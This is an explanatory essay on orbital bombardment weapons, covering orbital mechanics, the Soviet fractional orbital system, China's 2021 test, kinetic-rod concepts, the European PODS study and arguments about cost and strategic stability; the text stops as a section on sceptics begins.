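# Orbital bombardment weapons and strategic stability in an age of advanced AI

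## What orbital bombardment weapons are and how they developed

Orbital bombardment weapons strike targets on Earth from orbit, or from part of an orbit. The payload may be nuclear or conventional, and in one much-discussed design it is a heavy metal rod. Soviet and American engineers drew up the first plans in the early years of the space age. No country has used one of these weapons in war, but the Soviet Union kept a system on duty from 1969 to 1983, China tested something like a modern version in 2021, and European companies began studying a conventional one in November 2026.

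Specialists disagree about how much orbital bombardment weapons matter. Some think the ability to strike from orbit is worth paying for. Others think it adds little to the missiles that several countries already own. A third group fears that the weapons would make nuclear war more likely in a crisis, and expects advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to add to the danger. Much of the disagreement stems from how objects move in orbit, which most people picture incorrectly.

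### Falling around the Earth

Gravity 200 km up is still about 94 percent as strong as it is on the ground, so a satellite there is always falling. It stays up because it is also moving sideways very fast. *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (Stein, 2025) describes an object in orbit as falling over the horizon faster than it falls back to Earth.

The arithmetic is pleasingly exact. In one second, an object at 200 km drops about 4.6 metres. In the same second it travels about 7.8 km, and over that distance its circular path curves away from a straight line by the same 4.6 metres. So it ends the second no lower than it began. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, give the general rule for the speed a circular orbit needs:

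V = √(GM / (r + h)) ≈ 7.91 × (1 − h/2r) km/s

Here GM measures the strength of the Earth's pull, r is the Earth's radius (6,370 km) and h is the height of the orbit. Higher orbits are slower. All these weapons would fly in low Earth orbit or a little below it. Low Earth orbit is the region from about 160 to 2,000 km up, where one circuit takes roughly 90 to 130 minutes.

A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit beside it because the two are moving at the same speed. Bringing the bomb down takes a deorbit burn, in which a rocket slows it or pushes it downward until its path meets the atmosphere. A returning crew capsule uses a gentle burn, slowing by about a tenth of a kilometre per second and landing roughly half a world beyond where the burn began.

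A much larger burn brings the weapon down faster. Wright, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Fetter, at the University of Maryland, considered a warhead orbiting at 200 km with a rocket that can change its velocity by 1.5 km/s. To hit Washington, the rocket has to fire when the weapon is still 1,080 km short of the city, and impact follows 2.7 minutes later. Even after this burn, the weapon keeps most of its forward speed, so it always lands far ahead of where the burn began and cannot hit a target directly below it on that pass.

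A weapon in orbit also cannot stray far from the line its orbit traces over the ground unless it carries a good deal of extra fuel to push itself sideways. Because the Earth turns underneath, the weapon passes near a given city only now and then, so anyone who wants to be able to strike at any moment needs many weapons in orbit.

### How a ballistic missile differs

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and then its warhead coasts in a long arc. For a target 10,000 km away, Wright and Fetter calculate that the missile is travelling at about 6.9 km/s when its engines stop, which is too slow to stay in orbit. The warhead climbs to nearly 1,500 km, several times the height of the International Space Station, and comes down 30 to 35 minutes after launch.

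That arc helps a defender because it is high and predictable. Its height lets radars detect the warhead over the curve of the Earth from 4,000 to 5,000 km away. Once the engines have stopped and the warheads have separated, they coast under gravity, so tracking part of the arc by radar is enough to calculate where it ends.

A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) is a missile that puts its warhead into orbit, rather than on a ballistic arc, and brings it down before it completes one circuit. Orbiting at a height of 120 km requires a speed of 7.84 km/s, compared with 6.9 km/s for the ballistic arc. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, every kilogram needs nearly 30 percent more of it. The thin air at 120 km would soon drag a satellite down, but a warhead can fly that low because it needs only part of one circuit.

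Wright and Fetter estimate that flying that low cuts the range at which a ground radar can detect the weapon to perhaps 1,000 km. They also estimate that a FOBS would take about 18.5 minutes to fly the roughly 7,500 km from the Russian missile field at Vypolzovo to Washington, compared with about 30 minutes for a normal ballistic flight. The defender cannot be sure of the target until the deorbit burn is over.

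Orbital weapons also have no range limit, because a warhead in orbit can reach any point under its path. A missile fired from Russia can fly over Antarctica and reach the United States from the south after about 30,000 km, which no ballistic missile can do. However, the same rocket can deliver only a third to a half as much payload this way as on a ballistic trajectory.

### The kinds of weapon

The terminology for orbital bombardment weapons is not fully settled. In *Space-to-ground capabilities are the answer to deterring invasion of Taiwan*, Stone uses "fractional/orbital bombardment system" for any weapon, nuclear or conventional, that flies most of an orbit or waits in orbit for later use. That is a reasonable umbrella term, but it helps to distinguish between the weapons it covers because they differ a good deal in cost, legal status and whom they would frighten.

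The oldest concept is a nuclear bomb kept in orbit until someone orders it down. Planners around 1960 liked it because the final descent might take only minutes, and because such a short fall seemed likely to be more accurate than a long ballistic flight. They soon came to prefer missiles in silos and submarines, which kept the warheads under closer physical control and within reach of maintenance crews. Maintenance matters because modern warheads depend on tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and nobody has a good way to replenish it in space or to dispose of an old bomb that circles the Earth sixteen times a day. No public evidence shows that any country has ever stationed such a weapon, and since 1967 the Outer Space Treaty has barred its members from doing so. However, Wright and Fetter caution that inspectors today have no technical means of telling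 whether a satellite holds a warhead.

FOBS avoids the maintenance problem by keeping the weapon on the ground until the day it is used. In a related design, which some writers call a multiple orbit bombardment system, the weapon circles the Earth several times before coming down. Either system can deliver a plain warhead that falls through the atmosphere or a hypersonic glide vehicle, an unpowered craft that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

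No country has fielded either of the two non-nuclear designs. The first is a kinetic weapon, which carries no explosive and does its damage by the speed of impact. It is usually pictured as a long tungsten rod, because tungsten is dense and melts at a very high temperature. The second is a re-entry capsule with a conventional payload inside a heat-shielded shell, like those that bring crews and samples back from orbit.

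### What they are not

News reports often group orbital bombardment weapons with two other kinds of weapon, and the terminology makes them easy to confuse. Elefteriu (2026), in *Embracing orbital warfare*, defines "orbital warfare" as using assets in space to control space itself, although the term sounds as if it should include bombing the ground from orbit. The weapons used to control space are counterspace weapons, which attack satellites or the links that serve them.

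Confusing counterspace weapons with orbital bombardment weapons does the most harm in the case of Russia's reported nuclear satellite, which sounds like the orbital bomb of 1960. Lieutenant General James Adams, who directs the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told Congress in 2026 that Russia was still pursuing a satellite able to carry a nuclear device. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, he described the danger as one to the thousands of satellites that countries and companies operate, and did not mention cities. A bomb meant to damage satellites is a counterspace weapon, however alarming it may be for other reasons. Nuclear explosions have damaged satellites before. In 1962 the United States set off one at high altitude in the Starfish Prime test, and Stein recounts that the leftover radiation disabled Telstar, the first commercial communications satellite, after eight months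 in orbit.

Space-based interceptors are the other source of muddle. These are orbiting weapons meant to hit a missile in flight, and the United States wants them for Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that it began in 2025. As Scientific American explains, they have to be numerous because a hostile missile could rise from almost anywhere on the planet. They share a good deal with strike weapons: rockets, orbits, the need for large numbers, even some of the politics. Their target is a missile and not a place on the ground. (The line between interceptors and counterspace weapons is much thinner. Stein points out that a device built to shoot down missiles can also be turned on satellites.)

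### The Soviet system

Soviet interest in FOBS began as a response to American defences. In the early 1960s the United States had three large early-warning radar stations, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, all covering the northern approaches that Soviet ICBMs would use. The United States was also developing nuclear-tipped interceptors. A warhead from the south would pass behind the radars, leaving the interceptors with no radar data to aim with. In 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of "global missiles" that could fly over either pole.

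Three Soviet design bureaus competed to build an orbital bombardment weapon. Sergei Korolev, whose rockets had launched Sputnik and the first cosmonaut, proposed the Global Rocket 1, or GR-1, a three-stage missile of about 117 tonnes that would carry a single 2.2-megaton warhead into an orbit about 150 km up. The government approved it in September 1962. Its engines burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews could not keep the missile fuelled and ready in a silo. Engine development also fell behind schedule, and the project had ended by early 1965. Vladimir Chelomey's entry, the UR-200A, lost its chief patron when Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, and was abandoned soon afterward.

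That left Mikhail Yangel's R-36O, which was chosen in 1965, before any of the three designs had made a test flight. Yangel based it on the R-36, a heavy ICBM known in NATO as the SS-9 Scarp, whose propellants could be stored in its tanks for years. The designers added a third stage that held the warhead, a guidance system and a braking rocket. The guidance system used a radio altimeter and an inertial navigator to check the stage's path after it reached orbit and again just before the braking rocket fired. The warhead then separated and fell on its own.

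The tests started badly. On the first flight, on 16 December 1965, a stabilising instrument failed and the payload landed far from its target area. The braking rocket failed on the second, in February 1966. In March a fuelling mix-up spilled nitrogen tetroxide over the pad, and the fire destroyed the missile. The fourth test mostly worked, but the warhead did not separate from its guidance section. Crews then began launching from silos. On the first two attempts, the second stage burned for too long and put the payload into the wrong orbit, where it self-destructed. NATO radars tracked the debris, and small pieces of one failed missile fell on the American Midwest.

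The tests soon went better. Of ten flights in 1967, nine succeeded at least in part. By the end of testing in 1971, the Soviet Union had made 24 launches, six of which failed outright. It passed off many of the launches as satellite launches, and analysts still worry about this kind of disguise.

Writers disagree over when the R-36O entered service, mostly because "deployed" can mean several things. Stein gives 1967, the busiest year of testing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives 19 November 1968 for the first deployment and 25 August 1969 for the day the first regiment went on alert. Missilery.info's *R-36 strategic missile system with 8K69 orbital missile*, a Russian reference page, gives the same two dates and says the November date marks the government decree that adopted the missile. The later dates better indicate when the Soviet Union could have used it, but even they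 may be too early, since by one account the missiles received their nuclear warheads only in 1972.

The force never grew beyond one regiment, with 18 launchers at the Baikonur test range in Kazakhstan, at a time when the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs. Estimates of the warhead's yield vary widely. FAS's *R-36 / SS-9 SCARP* lists 5 megatons, based on Russian sources. Other Soviet figures run as high as 20 megatons, while Western intelligence estimated between 1 and 3.5.

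A large warhead made sense for the R-36O because the weapon was inaccurate. In test flights it was less accurate than ordinary ICBMs, although an official Soviet history listed precision among its advantages, at least compared with a ballistic missile flying a very long path. I see no need for an unusual explanation of the inaccuracy.

At orbital speed, starting a burn a tenth of a second late is enough to move the point of impact by about three-quarters of a kilometre.

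Western analysts thought that one likely target for the system was Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the United States planned to base missile interceptors. On that reading, a few orbital warheads would have knocked out the defences and cleared the way for the ICBMs that followed.

The United States had studied orbital bombs too, but concluded in 1963 that they offered few advantages over ICBMs and dropped its studies by 1965. When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, disclosed the Soviet project in November 1967, he said that it did not worry him. The Pentagon still took precautions, including a large south-facing radar at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that began operating in 1969 and is still running. Satellites introduced in the early 1970s could detect the heat of a missile launch anywhere, which removed most of the surprise from an attack by the southern route.

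The other reasons for having FOBS also disappeared. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries agreed to limit their missile defences, which left little for FOBS to evade. By then, Soviet submarines could also bring missiles close to the American coast. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, both sides agreed to give up fractional orbital missiles. Neither side ratified the treaty, but the Soviet Union complied. It began to dismantle the force in 1982 and took the last R-36O missiles off duty in January 1983.

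### Rods from orbit

The kinetic rod is an American idea that has received more magazine coverage than funding. Jerry Pournelle, who later became a science-fiction writer, came up with it while working at Boeing in the 1950s and called it Project Thor. Satellites would carry bundles of tungsten rods, often pictured at about the size of a telephone pole. On command, a rod would leave orbit, steer itself through the atmosphere and hit the ground fast enough to need no explosive.

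The idea appeared in an official document in 2003, when the US Air Force included "hypervelocity rod bundles" in its Transformation Flight Plan, a survey of capabilities it might want in later decades. The Air Force never announced a programme to build them, but some officers have remained interested in striking the ground from space. *Orbital Bombardment* (Szutar, 2026), a comparative study written for the Air War College by a lieutenant colonel in the US Space Force, has the alternative title "Global Strike from Space for the Win".

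### China's test of July 2021

FOBS was only of historical interest for almost four decades after the R-36O was retired. Then, on 16 October 2021, the *Financial Times* cited US intelligence sources in reporting that China had launched a rocket carrying a nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle on 27 July. The vehicle circled the globe and came down within two dozen miles (39 km) of its target. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) notes a follow-up report of a second test on 13 August, but almost no details of that test have become public.

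The Pentagon later made the main claim itself. Its 2022 report on China's armed forces, quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*, described the July flight as "the first fractional orbital launch of an ICBM" with a glide vehicle. According to the report, the vehicle flew about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes and hit the ground inside China. That distance is roughly the circumference of the Earth, so "fractional" understates how far the vehicle flew.

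Philstar's *Chinese hypersonic test included pathbreaking 2nd missile launch* (2021) reports that the vehicle missed its target by more than 20 miles (32 km), and that General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces, called this "close enough" for a first attempt. That was a fair judgment of a first attempt, but a weapon that missed by 32 km would be useless against a missile silo or a bunker, and could leave most of a city undamaged. The test showed that China could send a vehicle into orbit, around the world and back down through the atmosphere, but not that it had a weapon ready for service.

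In November, the *Financial Times* reported that the vehicle had released a separate object over the South China Sea while flying through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, records that the object had "no obvious target of its own" and fell into the water. If it was a missile, the launch was a remarkable feat, because releasing anything cleanly at such speeds is very hard. Marco Langbroek, who tracks military satellites from Leiden University, questioned whether it was a missile, a spent rocket stage or a discarded service module. The reason for the release was unknown when The War Zone published *China’s Hypersonic Mystery Weapon Released Its Own Payload And Nobody Knows Why*, and it is still not publicly known.

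China denied that there was any weapon. On 18 October 2021 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, described the event as "a routine test of space vehicle" to check whether spacecraft could be reused. A month later the Chinese embassy in Washington said that it was "not aware" of the test, which seems somewhat inconsistent with the ministry's account.

The denial has some basis, since China does have a reusable spaceplane. Wright and Fetter count four successful flights of it, the first in September 2020. They also point out that a country able to return a spaceplane from orbit has most of what it needs for an orbital weapon, so the 2021 test did not greatly surprise them. How the vehicle came down would distinguish the two explanations, because a spaceplane lands on a runway and a weapon hits the ground. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists asked at the time whether there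 was a runway at the landing site, and the only public answer is the Pentagon's statement that the vehicle "impacted". That statement makes a weapons test more likely, but the Pentagon is an interested party. It is also still unclear whether the vehicle was a true hypersonic glider.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought China's motive was almost certainly worry about a breakthrough in American missile defence. The Soviet Union had the same motive sixty years ago.

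### How many, and by when

Russia has also advertised a return to the southern route. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin said that Sarmat, a new heavy ICBM, could attack over either pole, and showed an animation of it doing so. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a US think tank, treats Sarmat as a revival of the Soviet approach and notes a test in May 2026.

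Official numbers are scarce. In a 13 May 2025 release, DIA (2025) named FOBS as one of six categories of missile threat to the United States, and its accompanying chart, *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), gave figures for them.

| | FOBS in 2025 | FOBS in 2035 | All ICBMs in 2035, FOBS included |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | none | 60 | 700 |
| Russia | none | fewer than 12 | 400 |

Sixty would be more than three times as many as the Soviet Union ever had, but still under a tenth the number of China's ICBMs, and DIA expects ordinary ballistic missiles to remain the main threat. The forecast deserves some caution because DIA prepared the chart to illustrate what Golden Dome would have to stop and did not publish its reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence for a jump from none to 60 in ten years, for a system with perhaps two known tests.

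Newer documents add little support for the estimate. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, reviews the Pentagon's December 2025 report and mentions no FOBS estimate in it. Korda also notes that the Pentagon now prints mainly what is new, so an omission does not mean that officials have changed their view. In the passage of the 2026 testimony on missile threats, Adams discussed hypersonic glide vehicles and Chinese and Russian efforts to defeat Golden Dome but gave no count of FOBS.

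### Why a few dozen weapons could matter

The case for worrying about 60 more warheads, when thousands already exist, depends on an idea from nuclear strategy. A small example is the easiest way to explain it.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles at bases whose locations everyone knows. Each missile carries three warheads, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one enemy missile. Whichever side fires first can use 67 missiles to destroy all 100 of the other side's and have 33 left to threaten with. Both governments know this, and each knows that the other does. Even if neither wants a war, one can start in a bad enough crisis if each suspects that the other is about to fire, because waiting then looks more dangerous than striking first.

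If each side now moves 40 of its missiles onto submarines that nobody can find, a surprise attack can still destroy the 60 on land, but the side attacked will retaliate with the other 40, which carry 120 warheads. Firing first no longer gains anything, so both sides can wait to see whether the alarm was false.

Strategists call the attack on the other side's missiles a counterforce strike. The submarines are a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. They bring about strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build arms. Stein likewise explains deterrence by each side's vulnerability to the other's retaliation, which leaves neither with a reason to strike first.

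An attacker could attack this arrangement without finding any submarines by launching a decapitation strike, which targets national leaders and the command system through which they would order retaliation. In the United States, only the president or a successor can authorise a nuclear strike, so an attacker might hope that killing a few people quickly would keep hundreds of missiles in their silos. Such a strike requires very few warheads, but it needs speed and surprise, the two advantages that people claim for weapons in orbit.

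FOBS can therefore strengthen or weaken strategic stability. Wright and Fetter argue that if it only gets warheads past missile defences, it should be stabilising, because a country that is surer of its second strike has less need to build more missiles. It is destabilising if it can arrive before leaders have time to react. The same missile might serve both purposes, and a government watching one being built cannot reliably tell which its owner intends.

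## The case for conventional strike from orbit

Most people who want conventional weapons in orbit want to hit targets on the other side of the world faster, not to get past missile defences. The United States can reach any target with a nuclear missile in about half an hour. For anything short of nuclear war, it has to wait for aircraft or depend on having a ship or base close enough.

The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how long a strike by bombers can take. Each B-2 carried two 30,000-pound (13.6-tonne) bombs, and the round trip took 37 hours. Hochberg (2026), in *Space-based warfare*, puts the cost at about $5 million per aircraft, excluding the accompanying tankers and fighters. Iran's air defences were no longer working by then, and the raid would have been riskier and more expensive against a country with working defences.

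"Elon Musk's Starship Heavy Could Revolutionize Warfare", an opinion piece by the physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur Michael Hochberg, makes the boldest recent case for an arsenal in orbit. A blog reposted it in April 2026 without naming the newspaper it came from, though the layout suggests *The Wall Street Journal*.

### What orbit would add

A satellite, unlike an aircraft, doesn't need a country's permission to fly over it. In 1986, France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace on the way from Britain to attack Libya, so the bombers took a longer route over the sea. A weapon in orbit also needs no foreign base or refuelling tankers, and it puts no pilot at risk.

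An orbital weapon could also arrive quickly. It can come down within minutes if it happens to be in the right place, and advocates promise strikes anywhere on Earth in about an hour. Speed would matter most against targets that move or are worth hitting only briefly, such as a missile launcher that has just come out of hiding. Hochberg's example is a runway, which an attacker has to keep hitting because repair crews can fill craters fast. He imagines a supply of munitions overhead that could hit the runway each time the crews had nearly finished.

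The most famous attraction of striking from orbit is speed at impact. An object moving at 3 km/s carries about as much energy as its own weight in TNT, so a dense enough dart might wreck a building or dig down to a bunker without explosives. Defenders would also have very little time to shoot it down. Hochberg thinks only the most sophisticated opponents could defend themselves.

Hochberg's best argument is that conventional weapons could make threats more credible. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the dispute is small, because everyone knows what carrying it out would mean. If conventional weapons could destroy some of the same targets, an opponent would have more reason to take the threat seriously. Hochberg compares the arsenal to a "fleet in being", the naval idea that battleships just over the horizon can influence an enemy without firing. Uncomfortably, though, the threat is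 more believable only because leaders would be more willing to carry it out.

### The older American search for speed

American officers made much the same case a generation ago, under the name of prompt global strike. Sills (2001), in *Space-Based Global Strike*, a paper for the Air War College, set the goal of a precise conventional strike "from U.S. soil to any point on the globe", with weapons arriving within 90 minutes of launch. Sills, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had himself spent ten years as a fighter pilot, complained that the Air Force was too attached to aeroplanes to think properly about anything else.

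At the time, the Air Force planned to respond to a distant crisis by moving aircraft, equipment and people to the region and starting operations within 48 hours. B-2s could instead attack from the United States. In the Kosovo war of 1999, they flew 30-hour missions from Missouri and dropped 11 percent of the bomb load in less than 1 percent of the sorties. But the United States had only 21 B-2s, so Sills expected the pace of any campaign from American soil to be quite limited.

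He examined two faster options. The United States could put conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, or build a reusable "space operations vehicle" that would release munitions in re-entry shells and then fly home. US Space Command had suggested in 1998 that a limited force of conventional missiles could be ready by 2005, with the reusable vehicle added by 2012 and a mature capability by 2020, but neither weapon was in service by those dates.

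The main obstacle, at least for the missiles, was political. Sills called rearming them "technically trivial", but when the Pentagon asked in 2006 for money to put conventional warheads on some of its Trident submarine missiles, Congress refused, largely out of fear that Russia would mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. A weapon already in orbit would avoid this confusion because no missile would rise from a submarine, but observers would still have to guess what was inside the satellite.

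Both of Sills's weapons would have been launched from the United States and passed through space on the way to their targets, rather than waiting in orbit. The old rationale is therefore a good argument for having a fast conventional weapon but a weaker one for keeping it in orbit. An advocate of orbital basing has to show that saving the last half-hour or so is worth the trouble, or that orbital basing is cheaper.

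### Precision Orbital Deep Strike

The most serious current project is European. On 18 November 2026, MBDA Deutschland and ATMOS Space Cargo announced an agreement on a concept called Precision Orbital Deep Strike (PODS). MBDA Deutschland is the German arm of MBDA, Europe's largest missile maker. MBDA is a joint venture of Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo (dpa-AFX, *MBDA vereinbart Zusammenarbeit mit Raumfahrtfirma Atmos*, 2026). ATMOS is a German start-up that develops capsules for returning cargo from orbit. "Deep strike" is the military term for precise attacks far behind an opponent's front line.

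The agreement sets up joint feasibility studies, with the aim of designing, developing and demonstrating the weapon. According to Newdick's *Europe Is Exploring Orbital Deep Strike Weapons* (2026), the first work will cover the system's architecture, its feasibility, how to fit a payload into it and what the companies might demonstrate. MBDA stated that actual development would need a further assessment, separate agreements and any legally required permits, according to a report from the news agency dpa in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a Bavarian weekly. Ruitenberg (2026) accurately describes the work as study in the headline *MBDA and German startup Atmos team up to study space-based strike weapons*.

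ATMOS had been working on the idea for some time. In early November, *The Times* of London reported that the company was developing a prototype concept in which a satellite would carry a conventional projectile inside a protective re-entry vehicle. Russian state television's website picked the story up at once, and Mulko (2026), in *В Германии тайно разрабатывают космическое оружие неограниченной дальности*, summarised it for Russian readers as a secret German weapon of unlimited range. Although Mulko called the weapon secret, the article also reported that Sebastian Klaus, the chief executive of ATMOS, had said openly that he wanted a large defence partner, perhaps MBDA, which he thought would help with mass production and with the legal and political questions.

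As far as the companies have described the concept, capsules carrying munitions would circle in low Earth orbit. On command, a capsule would leave orbit, and its casing would protect the munition from the heat of re-entry. CPM Defence Network's *PODS* (2026) reports that the casing would drop away before the munition reached its target. The German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, which Newdick cites, wrote that the system could eventually involve dozens of capsules. It is still unclear whether a capsule would fly on to a landing site after releasing its weapon or be lost in the attack.

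The payload would be fairly small. ATMOS says Phoenix 2, its next civilian vehicle, can carry 100 kg, and CPM Defence Network cites *Handelsblatt* for a later figure of up to 500 kg. The 500 kg figure is about the weight of a Taurus cruise missile's warhead. Fifty capsules at 500 kg each would carry 25 tonnes, slightly less than the weight of the two bombs on one B-2.

Klaus has reportedly described a system that could reach any point on Earth in under 60 minutes. Newdick is rightly sceptical. That time has to include the wait for a suitable capsule to orbit into position, so it depends partly on how many capsules Europe would pay for and how their orbits would be arranged.

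### What the 2025 flight showed

ATMOS has flown once, on 21 April 2025, when its Phoenix 1 capsule went into orbit attached to the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. Newdick credits the flight with showing that the company's re-entry technology could survive orbit and the return through the atmosphere. The main component of that technology is an inflatable decelerator, which serves as both heat shield and brake.

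The flight did not show that ATMOS can steer a vehicle in orbit by itself, or recover one for another flight. Steering is the more important gap for a weapon, because accuracy begins with the timing of the deorbit burn. A cargo company can tolerate errors that would make a weapon useless, since a recovery ship can sail a few kilometres to fetch a capsule.

The decelerator also conflicts with one of the traditional reasons for wanting such a weapon, its high-speed impact. The device sheds speed, while a kinetic weapon needs to keep as much as possible. If PODS relies on a similar brake, the munition would probably need an explosive warhead and would hit much like a bomb or missile from an aircraft, which might be adequate. Newdick says the payload could be a kinetic projectile or a munition that emerges after re-entry, and the companies have not said which they prefer.

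### Objections and replies

Newdick has other objections besides steering. A weapon's fuses, sensors and guidance would have to survive extreme heat and rapidly changing air resistance during re-entry. Neither company has explained how the munition would find its target. A constellation also costs money even if it is never used, because the capsules need ground stations and eventually replacements, and it may deliver little firepower for the price. According to Mulko's summary, *The Times* raised similar doubts about cost and feasibility, and also pointed to the unsettled state of European law on such weapons.

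The companies can fairly answer much of this by saying that they have only agreed to study whether the idea would work. They also say their skills are complementary, since MBDA knows guidance and warheads and ATMOS knows re-entry. That division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open how a munition would leave a hot, fast capsule and start steering. The companies have given no public detail on accuracy or the type of payload. They describe PODS as a dedicated defence project, separate from the civilian Phoenix programme.

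Their reply on military value is mostly about Europe and Russia. Klaus, a former officer in Germany's special forces, traces the company's interest in a weapon to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CPM Defence Network notes that PODS could in theory reach any target in the world, including Russia, and describes the principle behind it as roughly "if others do it, we have to be able to do it too". Thomas Gottschild, who runs MBDA Deutschland, said he wanted to give the armed forces a "sovereign European capability". Klaus emphasized infrastructure. Dossett's *Dropping missiles from orbit?* (2026) gives his statement in English as, "Orbital transportation and return form a new layer of strategic infrastructure."

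The worry behind this is real. European countries have long relied on the United States for much of their ability to strike deep inside Russia, and they are now less sure that it will always help. Russia would have to take a European weapon with no range limit into account, whatever the United States decided. But Europe could reach deep inside Russia without a weapon in orbit. MBDA is also working with Britain on a hypersonic glide vehicle that should fly more than 2,500 km, and Moscow is only about 1,600 km from Berlin. The project is also meant to support European sovereignty, but ATMOS's only capsule so far reached space on an American rocket.

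### Official reactions

German policy was moving in this direction before the agreement. In 2025 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced €35 billion over five years for space projects and space security. He said that Germany had to be able to deter in space too and should discuss offensive capabilities there. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, he made no binding statement at the time on whether Germany might put weapons in orbit.

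Russia has treated the matter as settled. On 26 November 2026 the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, responded to reports that Russia planned to launch a satellite with a nuclear charge. RIA Novosti's *Захарова прокомментировала домыслы Запада о деятельности России в космосе* (2026) quotes her as calling the reports "absurd" and saying they served to justify "destructive steps" by Germany to place its own weapons in space, with many billions in funding. She did not name PODS or either company there. Sputnik Iran's *زاخارووا* (2026), from the Persian service of a Russian state outlet, draws a clearer connection, reporting that she accused German media of distracting attention from a "deep strike" programme.

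Zakharova described a feasibility study as if Germany were already deploying a weapon, and the billions probably refer to Pistorius's general space budget. Even so, the study alone gave Moscow a talking point within eight days.

### The argument from cheap rockets

Cost has always been the standard objection to weapons in orbit. One of Project Thor's tungsten rods would weigh around nine tonnes. At $10,000 per kilogram, a typical price for the older generation of big rockets, launching one would cost about $90 million, excluding the rod itself.

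Advocates now think that reusable rockets will remove this objection. SpaceX is developing Starship, a very large rocket whose two stages are both meant to be reusable. Ars Technica's *Payloads used to dictate the terms of launch. That's finally changing* (2026) puts its capacity at more than 100 tonnes to low Earth orbit. Hochberg puts today's lowest launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram, on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and says Musk is aiming for $10. He would be content with $100. At that price, the nine-tonne rod would cost $900,000 to launch.

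Cheap launch would also give designers alternatives to tungsten. They use tungsten when every kilogram is expensive to launch, but if launch costs very little, they can use steel, or put an ordinary guided bomb inside a disposable heat-resistant shell, and accept the extra weight. These alternatives would matter to American planners because China mines most of the world's tungsten.

Hochberg's arsenal is of this second kind. He wants tens of thousands of small munitions in orbit, with different types for attacking tanks, ships, aircraft and bunkers. In his central example, thousands of 200-pound (91 kg) bombs land at the same moment on power stations, government buildings, railway crossings and road junctions. Ten thousand such bombs would weigh about 900 tonnes, or nine full Starship loads. At $100 per kilogram, launching them would cost about $90 million, roughly the price of one modern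 fighter jet. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, it would cost nearly $1.4 billion.

His comparison with the B-2 gives a rough idea of how far launch prices have to fall. Carrying 27 tonnes of bombs for five million dollars works out to a little over $180 per kilogram, so orbit starts to look competitive somewhere below that. The comparison is unfair to orbit because it ignores the bomber's enormous purchase price, but it also leaves out the heat shield, the braking rocket and the upkeep of an orbital weapon that may wait for years. Hochberg also compares SpaceX's current prices with what Musk hopes to achieve later.

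The whole argument rests on several assumptions, some of which he states more clearly than others.

| Assumption | What advocates expect | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $100 per kg, with $10 as Musk's goal | About $1,500 per kg, by Hochberg's figure |
| Rocket | Starship, flying often and carrying over 100 tonnes | Still experimental in July, according to Ars Technica |
| Munition price | Cheap enough to throw away; Hochberg gives no figure | No orbital munition on sale to compare |
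| Numbers | Tens of thousands of munitions for Hochberg; dozens of capsules for PODS | No known conventional strike weapons in orbit |
| Time to target | Minutes for Hochberg; under an hour for PODS | Undemonstrated |
| Accuracy | Good enough for a small bomb to hit a road junction | Undemonstrated |
| Competition | The United States keeps cheap launch to itself | China is developing reusable rockets too |

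The munition itself may be the most important cost. A kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one costs a few tens of thousands of dollars, while a Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million. An orbital munition has to survive launch, storage in a vacuum and re-entry, and then find its target. If each one costs as much as a Tomahawk, ten thousand would cost about $20 billion, and the price of launch would hardly matter.

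Hochberg wants the United States to treat Starship's key technologies as national secrets and to shut China and Russia out of the Western launch industry, because he believes that very cheap launch creates a natural monopoly. Without that monopoly, rival countries would be able to put the same weapons in orbit and threaten American targets such as railway crossings.

Cheap rockets also make the alternative Sills preferred more practical. Hochberg himself notes that a rocket on a suborbital path can reach any point on Earth in about an hour. If Starship became as cheap and routine as he hopes, the United States could keep its bombs in a warehouse and launch them when needed. Bombs stored in orbit would arrive sooner, but they would be harder to maintain because nobody could easily reach them.

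### Who is paying

Governments and companies are already spending substantial sums on technology related to these weapons. SpaceX is building Starship, and NASA is paying for a version that can land on the Moon. In 2022 the US Air Force gave SpaceX a contract worth about $102 million to study delivering cargo, such as disaster relief and military supplies, by rocket. Germany has €35 billion for space, but dpa's report on the PODS agreement does not connect any of it to the project.

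PODS is at the study stage, and the companies would need new agreements to go further. Hochberg's arsenal is only a proposal, and it depends on a rocket that has not yet been proven to fly as cheaply as he needs.

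## The case that orbital weapons add little to existing missiles

Sceptics mostly accept that engineers could build orbital weapons, but they doubt that the weapons would add much to what a country's missiles, submarines and aircraft can already do, often with less effort.

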